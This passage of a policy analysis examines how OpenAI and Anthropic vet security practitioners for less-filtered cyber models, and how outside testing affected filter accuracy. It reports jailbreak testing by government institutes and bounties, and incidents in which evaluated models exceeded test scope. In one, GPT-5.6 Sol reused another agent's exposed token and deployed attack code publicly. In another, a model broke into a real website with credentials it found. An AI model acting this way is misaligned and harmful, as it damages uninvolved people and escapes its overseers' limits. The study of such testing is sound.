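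OpenAI treats data retention separately from access. Customers whose agreements bar OpenAI from keeping any of their data must set up what it calls Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model. OpenAI therefore still wants some safety check on these customers' traffic.

Identity checks also seem to exclude people unintentionally. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one applicant says they were born in Estonia and live there on a residence permit. They had bought a security key for €94 to meet the passkey rule, but Persona repeatedly failed to verify photographs of their permit card. Another user, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, reports more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a Korean identity card. A second way to prove identity, such as a video call with a trained reviewer, would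 probably have solved both problems.

#### Makers of security products

The rules on customer-facing products affect many more people than those at the companies that apply. A school or small clinic rarely employs anyone who could use a trusted-access account, so it buys a scanner or monitoring service and relies on the vendor.

Developers restrict such products because a vendor could pass looser filters on to unvetted customers. In October, Anthropic accepted managed services, in which the vendor's staff operate the model, but wasn't yet reviewing applications for products. By early December, it was accepting products for defensive work if customers could not direct the model or see its raw output. It still had no route for products that customers can prompt themselves. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members from using their access for customers and refers them to its partner programme.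 Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported the programme's launch in June.

Anthropic's distinction is sensible, because a vendor can limit a scanner to finding and repairing flaws. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own code-scanning products, so they decide when possible competitors may use their models. Fouad Matin of OpenAI said in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Developers can hardly avoid picking them while they control access to a tool that gives a security company an edge over its rivals. Applying the same published conditions to their own products would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

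### The US government's part in approving customers

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI had agreed to this short-lived restriction at the administration's request, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

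GPT-5.6 Sol later became generally available. The US government has a narrower, continuing role in Anthropic's programme, where it and Anthropic jointly review each new applicant for Specialized Access, the top tier for testing critical infrastructure. A government may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no business register would show. It also has a legitimate interest in who learns to attack the national grid.

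Anthropic doesn't explain how it shares the decision with officials. An applicant can't tell whether officials advise or hold a veto, what they look for, or how to correct any wrong information they have. The partisan dismissal of Moussouris during the Fable 5 dispute suggests that politics could also affect the outcome.

Foreign defenders, such as a European grid operator, must also accept a review involving another country's government and explain which attacks they want to try before their testers can use this tier. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad. A review by the defenders' own government might be easier to accept, though Anthropic would then have to decide which governments to trust.

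### The access that OpenAI withdrew in August 2026

Members who pass the checks can still lose access. On 19 August 2026, members of Daybreak Blue began to report that their access had disappeared without warning. One had passed verification eight days earlier, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another thread on OpenAI's forum. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relays a TechCrunch report that five researchers had lost access. OpenAI told one of them it was "an issue on our end", and asked those affected to verify their identity again. OpenAI had announced a pause in some of its model training the same week, so the withdrawals could have looked like part of a wider clampdown.

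OpenAI gave a slightly different explanation on its help page, saying it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It called this "our error". OpenAI did not say whether the fault had removed people who qualified or had admitted people who did not, whom the correction then removed. In the second case, some of the rejections that followed were right.

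Verifying again did not work for everyone. Several members wrote that Persona accepted their documents but OpenAI still found them ineligible, and some were locked out after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a member who had used the programme for more than a month writes that support staff confirmed a technical fault had caused their loss of access and advised reapplying. After the new application failed, the staff said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the result.

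This was OpenAI's stated policy. Its help page said that support staff could not override or explain a result, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. The rule makes some sense against impostors, who would use each explanation to improve the next attempt. But here OpenAI had made the mistake, and the rule left people it had already approved with no remedy.

Forum threads attract people with problems, so they can't show how common these failures were. OpenAI said the fault affected "a limited set of users", but complaints had started before August. One researcher lost access on 7 July because a paid subscription had lapsed, resubscribed as OpenAI's e-mail suggested, and then failed verification with the documents that had worked before. That researcher and several others moved to Anthropic's programme, which some of them found much easier to join. Another applicant, who was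 paying £90 a month and checking their own code, had become afraid to ask any security question in case OpenAI banned the account.

### Ways to make the decisions fairer

Anthropic and OpenAI give applicants quite different information and chances to correct a mistake.

| | Anthropic, early December 2026 | OpenAI, August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Detailed lists of evidence for Red Team Access | General factors, such as identity, risk and intended use |
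| Deadline | Targets for the two lower tiers | None published |
| Reason for a rejection | None promised | None available from support staff |
| Another attempt | After seven days | No retries, according to the August help page |
| Appeal | None described | None, according to the August help page |

Published criteria help honest applicants most, and they carry little risk if the evidence is hard to fake. Knowing that Anthropic accepts a recent public credit for finding a flaw doesn't help a criminal who has never found one. OpenAI uses vaguer criteria, such as an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could count against someone who protects a single clinic. Anthropic now explains more clearly what evidence it accepts, but less clearly why it rejects applicants. Its October page listed general reasons for turning an organisation down, including the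 organisation's customers and location, and the early-December version omits them.

Deadlines matter because a late approval may be useless to a tester whose contract has started. Anthropic's deadlines are only targets, but it gives applicants a lower tier of access while they wait. This is more useful than a strict deadline, which could push reviewers to reject difficult cases to save time.

Developers can give reasons for a rejection without revealing how they detect fraud. An applicant could learn that the problem was an unreadable document, an ineligible plan, a restricted country, missing evidence or a security concern. Only the security concern would need to stay vague. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which covers a different check, already lists common causes of failure, such as sending a scan instead of the original document. For ordinary identity checks, Forrester's *Anthropic’s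 Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic allows further attempts after a technical failure and then lets users contact the company through a form.

An appeal would have helped most in August. Someone who had no part in the original decision could have compared the old approval with the new rejection and asked for another document if necessary. To limit the workload, developers could allow one appeal per application and give priority to people who had lost access they already used. Members could keep their access until the appeal was over, unless their account looked stolen or abusive.

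The most ambitious remedy is to have an independent body do the vetting. Anthropic already relies on outsiders for part of it, accepting accreditation from the testers' body CREST and full membership of FIRST. An independent body could check a small firm or a lone researcher once, and every developer could accept the result. Applicants would give their identity documents to one organisation instead of several, and that organisation would have no products to protect.

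But an impostor who fooled this body would get into every programme at once, and a defender it wrongly rejected could not apply anywhere else. The body would also need practitioners from small firms and poorer countries on its board, or it might favour the companies that pay its fees. Developers would still have to watch for misuse, because only they can see the traffic. They could suspend a suspicious account immediately and let the independent body decide within a few days whether to restore it.

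## Has collaboration made models safer and more useful?

A developer can make a filter look better by changing its threshold and publishing only the figure that improves. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 security requests, a stricter threshold cuts missed harmful requests from 25 to 5 but blocks 9,950 more legitimate ones.

Both errors therefore have to fall before anyone can say that working with outsiders has made a model safer and more useful. A new filter that missed 15 harmful requests and blocked 3,000 legitimate ones would beat the standard setting on both counts, which changing the threshold alone could not do. A filter that reduces one error and holds the other steady is also better, but the developer has to measure the steady one just as carefully. The filter policy also has to stay the same, because a developer that stops treating some kind of request as harmful will block less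 without having built a better filter.

Developers also improve their filters without outside help, so a fall in both kinds of error doesn't prove that collaboration caused it. Proving that requires evidence linking a particular change to something outsiders found or complained about.

### What outside testers found

The clearest connection comes from government testing in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with the two institutes, which attacked several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them early versions of the filters, copies of the models with and without safeguards, its detailed content rules and notes on known weaknesses. The testers could also see the score the filter gave each attempt, so unlike ordinary attackers, they could tell a near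 miss from a complete failure.

The institutes found several ways to get harmful requests past the filters, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it redesigned its safeguards, because a patch would have left similar jailbreaks working. The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account in September 2025.

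Government testers found specific faults in Anthropic's filters and Anthropic repaired them, so it is reasonable to credit the collaboration. But Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmful requests the repaired filters caught, or whether they blocked more legitimate ones. The filters had also long focused on a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The work is good evidence that government testers can strengthen a filter, but weaker evidence that they can do so for security requests, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart.

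Tests of cybersecurity filters in 2026 had mixed results. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many steps. Four private firms later tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's safeguards may well have improved between the two tests, but the results don't show by how much because the testers and criteria were different.

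Before its release, Fable 5 went through other outside tests besides the bug bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that one partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, AISI "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak during a brief test. Anthropic released the model anyway, reasoning that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak but could make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

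SC Media adds that the bounty involved about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, which worked only for specific tasks. That is roughly one attempt every 36 seconds, so many were probably automated or small variations of each other. The bounty is reassuring about attacks that many people would think of, but less so about those a patient expert might devise. AISI had much less time and still made progress, which suggests that developers need both bounties and expert testing.

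Anthropic also attacked the filter with its own automated tools, which could take up to 400 turns and go back a step whenever the filter blocked them. They succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, a roughly tenfold reduction. Most of the tasks were simple, and SC Media quotes the company as saying it had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

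Some of that reduction came from the wider safety margin on Fable 5, which blocked more legitimate work. The Hacker News (2026) points out that Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions counts every fallback, including correct ones, so the share of sessions with a false positive was also under 5%. There is no matching figure for Opus 4.8, so the change in false positives can't be compared with the fall in successful attacks. The trade-off is clearer for the July filter, which stopped one technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests.

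Outside testing has caused some harm, because testers often need models with their safeguards reduced. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two of its testing partners. AISI had given AI agents internet access so they could download tools while attacking a simulated network. AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Sol reused an access token that another agent had left exposed and put attack code on a publicly reachable server. The set-up didn't work, and there was no evidence that any outside system had contacted it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days into the evaluation and contained the activity within about an hour.

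The other partner, Irregular, had meant to run its tests offline but had misconfigured the environment. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, so the model broke into the real one and used login details it found there. OpenAI promised to review how it and its partners agree on the scope of tests, isolate the models and decide when to stop them. Independent testing is still worthwhile, but its benefits should be weighed against damage to people who never agreed to take part.

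### Fewer blocks on Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The evidence on legitimate requests comes mostly from successive versions of Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a policy change that let anyone use the public model to find flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without the source code.

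In June, security practitioners argued for something close to Anthropic's September policy when they defended flaw-finding as ordinary defensive work. In July, Anthropic still wanted to block searches for flaws that other models couldn't find. The practitioners may have persuaded the company by September, but Anthropic doesn't credit them, and it had already allowed source-code searches on Claude Opus 5.

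The new policy also makes the change in blocks harder to interpret. A search for a very obscure flaw in source code counted as harmful in July and as acceptable in September, so some blocks disappeared because Anthropic had changed its policy. Something similar happened in biology. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these fallbacks in biology by about 85%, a reduction that was much easier to achieve because the original rule covered nearly the whole subject.

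Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. It defines false positives as blocks on uses the filter isn't meant to stop, so the redrawn line alone shouldn't explain the drop. Fable 5 launched before Anthropic tightened the filter in July, which means Anthropic did more than reverse that change. Fable 5.1 was still more likely than Opus 5 to block a request, because Anthropic had given the more capable model a wider safety margin.

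Fable 5.1's filter got the maximum score on harmful requests in Anthropic's own coverage test. That is a good result, but it means the test can't show whether the next version is better. For requests to find security flaws, Anthropic sampled real traffic flagged by its monitoring and had a language model sort it into defensive and offensive requests. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive traffic than Fable 5 did. However, the language model may make the same mistakes as the filter. If both mistake a malware analyst's question for an attacker's, the test counts the block as correct.

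The comparison between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 comes closest to meeting the two-error standard. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's claims of about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and equally robust safeguards. The value of that reduction depends almost entirely on whether the robustness claim is true. In the invented example, the standard filter blocks 475 harmful requests and 4,975 legitimate ones, or 5,450 altogether. A 60% cut leaves 2,180 blocks. If the new filter still blocks the same 475 harmful requests, it blocks 1,705 legitimate ones, about two-thirds fewer than before. But if the cut applies evenly to both kinds, the filter blocks 190 harmful requests and misses 310.

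Anthropic has good reason to avoid the second outcome, and its statement about robustness makes that outcome unlikely. An outside tester could find out by attacking both versions with the same techniques for the same number of hours. Even a favourable result would not show how much practitioners contributed, because Anthropic had been planning since June to reduce false positives. No comparable block rate appears to be public for Claude Opus 5.5.

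### What vetted users gained

Refusals fell much more for OpenAI's specialised models. In August 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
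| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says the newer Cyber model addressed feedback from security researchers who kept getting refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. This is one of the few published cases of a developer connecting practitioners' complaints to a measured change in a model.

However, the test counts every refusal as a failure, so a model with no safeguards would score near 100%. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that reads protected browser data on a Mac, which a penetration tester and a thief might both want. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Whether that is an improvement depends on who holds the accounts. In the earlier invented example, an exemption became the worse choice once vetted users sent about 4% of the harmful requests. OpenAI has not published its own figure for that share, which would show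 whether its programme is above or below such a threshold.

Daybreak Blue scored low on a test that OpenAI built from the kind of work it reserves for Red. Blue may still have helped responders a great deal with ordinary work such as reading logs. Most defenders do this kind of work, but no one has published a completion rate for it.

A model that refuses less isn't always better at security work. On OpenAI's test of finding flaws and reporting them well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general-purpose Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on a difficult test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, within the standard limit of 300 turns. A team choosing between them would want to know how many finished, correct results each model produced per week, which a completion rate only partly measures.

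Members' own accounts combine the effects of better reasoning and fewer refusals. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of on-and-off attempts. He credits both changes. His experience is encouraging, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

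### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Trusted access is meant to make software safer, so the number of repaired flaws is a better measure than the number of answered requests. The largest figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reports that the project's roughly 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software by 22 May 2026. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, which is the most informative figure because it counts repairs.

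Anthropic used the same model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results stage by stage.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that outside firms or Anthropic had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that proved to be real | 1,587 |
| Assessed flaws that proved to be high or critical | 1,094 |
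| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real, which is a good result for an automated search. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 patched out of 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, or about 6%.

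Anthropic gives some fair reasons for the low numbers. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws, and some fix them without announcing it. Many were also overwhelmed, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the figures "fishy" and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic could not reasonably have released everything, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but withholding the details left outsiders unable to check its claims.

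By around the start of September, Anthropic had updated its public list of findings, so a little more could be checked. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the list for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The list included 2,736 of 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202 and received another 2,096 that had no confirmed fix. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked 2 as duplicates, and the remaining 191 were awaiting disclosure.

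Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings are real, since withdrawals outnumber repairs. Of the 449 findings with a final outcome, 45% ended in a repair. That comparison is probably too harsh, because a maintainer can dismiss a mistaken report in an afternoon, while a real flaw takes weeks to fix. Anthropic had also sent maintainers more than 1,100 unchecked findings at their request, which would include more mistakes. Another 2,096 cases are still open, and their outcomes will show whether Garrity or Anthropic is right.

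His criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A count of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings could therefore be nearly twice as high as one based on the maintainers'. Anthropic's records were also inconsistent, with 421 repairs on its dashboard and 202 on the list. Even if the higher number is correct, most of the reported findings had not been repaired.

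Vulnerabilities get fixed much faster when the people looking for them own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product, Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can't work at that pace, and giving vetted researchers a stronger model may only add to the volunteers' backlog. More support for checking reports and fixing bugs would probably help these volunteers more than loosening filters for the researchers who send the reports. Anthropic has begun to support some of this work through Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation.

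OpenAI has published fewer of the totals needed to judge its results. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, at least five in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database. They also found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and Google issued a fix. In August, OpenAI was still reporting the flaws in the operating systems and database, and it gave no count of false alarms or completed repairs. Because OpenAI's own staff did this work, it is evidence of what the model can do for a defender but not of what members of Daybreak have achieved.

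### Separating collaboration from better models

Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The filters, access and model all changed between the two searches, and the model probably mattered most. Results kept improving within the programme. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic in November that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, even though earlier searches had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. A report on a programme's first year could easily credit the programme with gains that came from the model.

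Comparing models released at about the same time gives a better idea of what restricted access adds. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, a useful but modest gain of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that other leading models had all missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, which means at least one of those models had found each of the rest. A defender using a slightly weaker model with loosened filters might get most of the benefit, at least on work like this. Tests on known flaws are also weaker evidence because some of them may have appeared in a model's training data.

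No one can count the attacks that these repairs prevented. A repair prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found the flaw and used it on a system that now has the update. Criminals might never have noticed many of the flaws, and other defenders would have found some anyway. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Misuse by vetted members is just as hard for outsiders to count because the companies seldom report it, so the public record of these programmes consists mostly of their successes.

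### A study that measures both errors

A developer could measure how much collaboration helps by running two experiments, one on the filter and one on access. The experiments need different designs because an access programme can be useful to its members even if practitioners did not help write its rules.

The developer would build two versions of the filter for the same model, with the same computing budget and training time. For version A, it would write the policy and label the training examples by itself. For version B, practitioners would revise the disputed rules and label the requests near the boundary. The developer would then test both versions on the same unseen requests, labelled by other practitioners and its own misuse investigators.

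If only practitioners label requests as legitimate or not, version B will have an unfair advantage because it learned from people with the same outlook. Investigators who have seen real attacks should also label every request, and results for requests on which the two groups disagree should be reported separately. If version B does better only on those requests, practitioners have changed the policy without making the filter more accurate.

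To keep a change of threshold from determining the result, the developer could adjust both versions until each missed 1% of the harmful requests, then compare how many legitimate requests they blocked. If version A blocked 6% and version B blocked 4%, the practitioners' work would have removed a third of the false positives without letting more harmful requests through. The developer could then hold false positives at 5% and compare how many harmful requests each version missed. A version that did better in both comparisons could be set to a threshold between the two test settings to reduce both kinds of error.

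The set of harmful requests has to be large, because good filters miss very few. If a filter misses 10 out of 1,000, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 misses out of 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%. Attackers also adapt, which a fixed set doesn't test for, so outside testers should spend equal time trying to get past each version of the filter without knowing which is which.

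The developer could evaluate the access programme using its existing queue. Suppose 900 applicants pass vetting and the staff can admit 300 a month. The developer would choose the first 300 by lottery and compare them with the 600 still waiting. Everyone would have the same public models during that month, so a new release would affect both groups. An incident responder who is responding to an active break-in should skip the queue and be left out of the comparison.

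The study should record how long members of each group take to finish ordinary tasks, how often a filter blocks legitimate work and how many confirmed flaws are fixed within 60 days. The last measure needs a longer follow-up, with each flaw credited to the group its finder belonged to when they found it. Some waiting applicants will turn to an open-weight model. The researchers should keep them in the results, because these applicants would do the same if the programme didn't exist.

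A study of this size would provide little evidence about misuse. If one account in 1,000 is misused, there is about a 74% chance that a group of 300 contains none. The developer would have to publish confirmed misuse across the whole programme for a year or more, along with the number of active accounts and an estimate of how much misuse its checks fail to detect.

An outside auditor would hold the test requests, draw the lots and inspect a random sample of logs. AISI and CAISI have the experience to run the attacks. CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the controls on Fable 5, which makes it a less natural judge of false positives, so a university group might judge those instead. The auditor's contract should let it publish the results whatever they are, and the auditor should define success before anyone sees the data. The developer would publish both error rates for each version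 of the filter.
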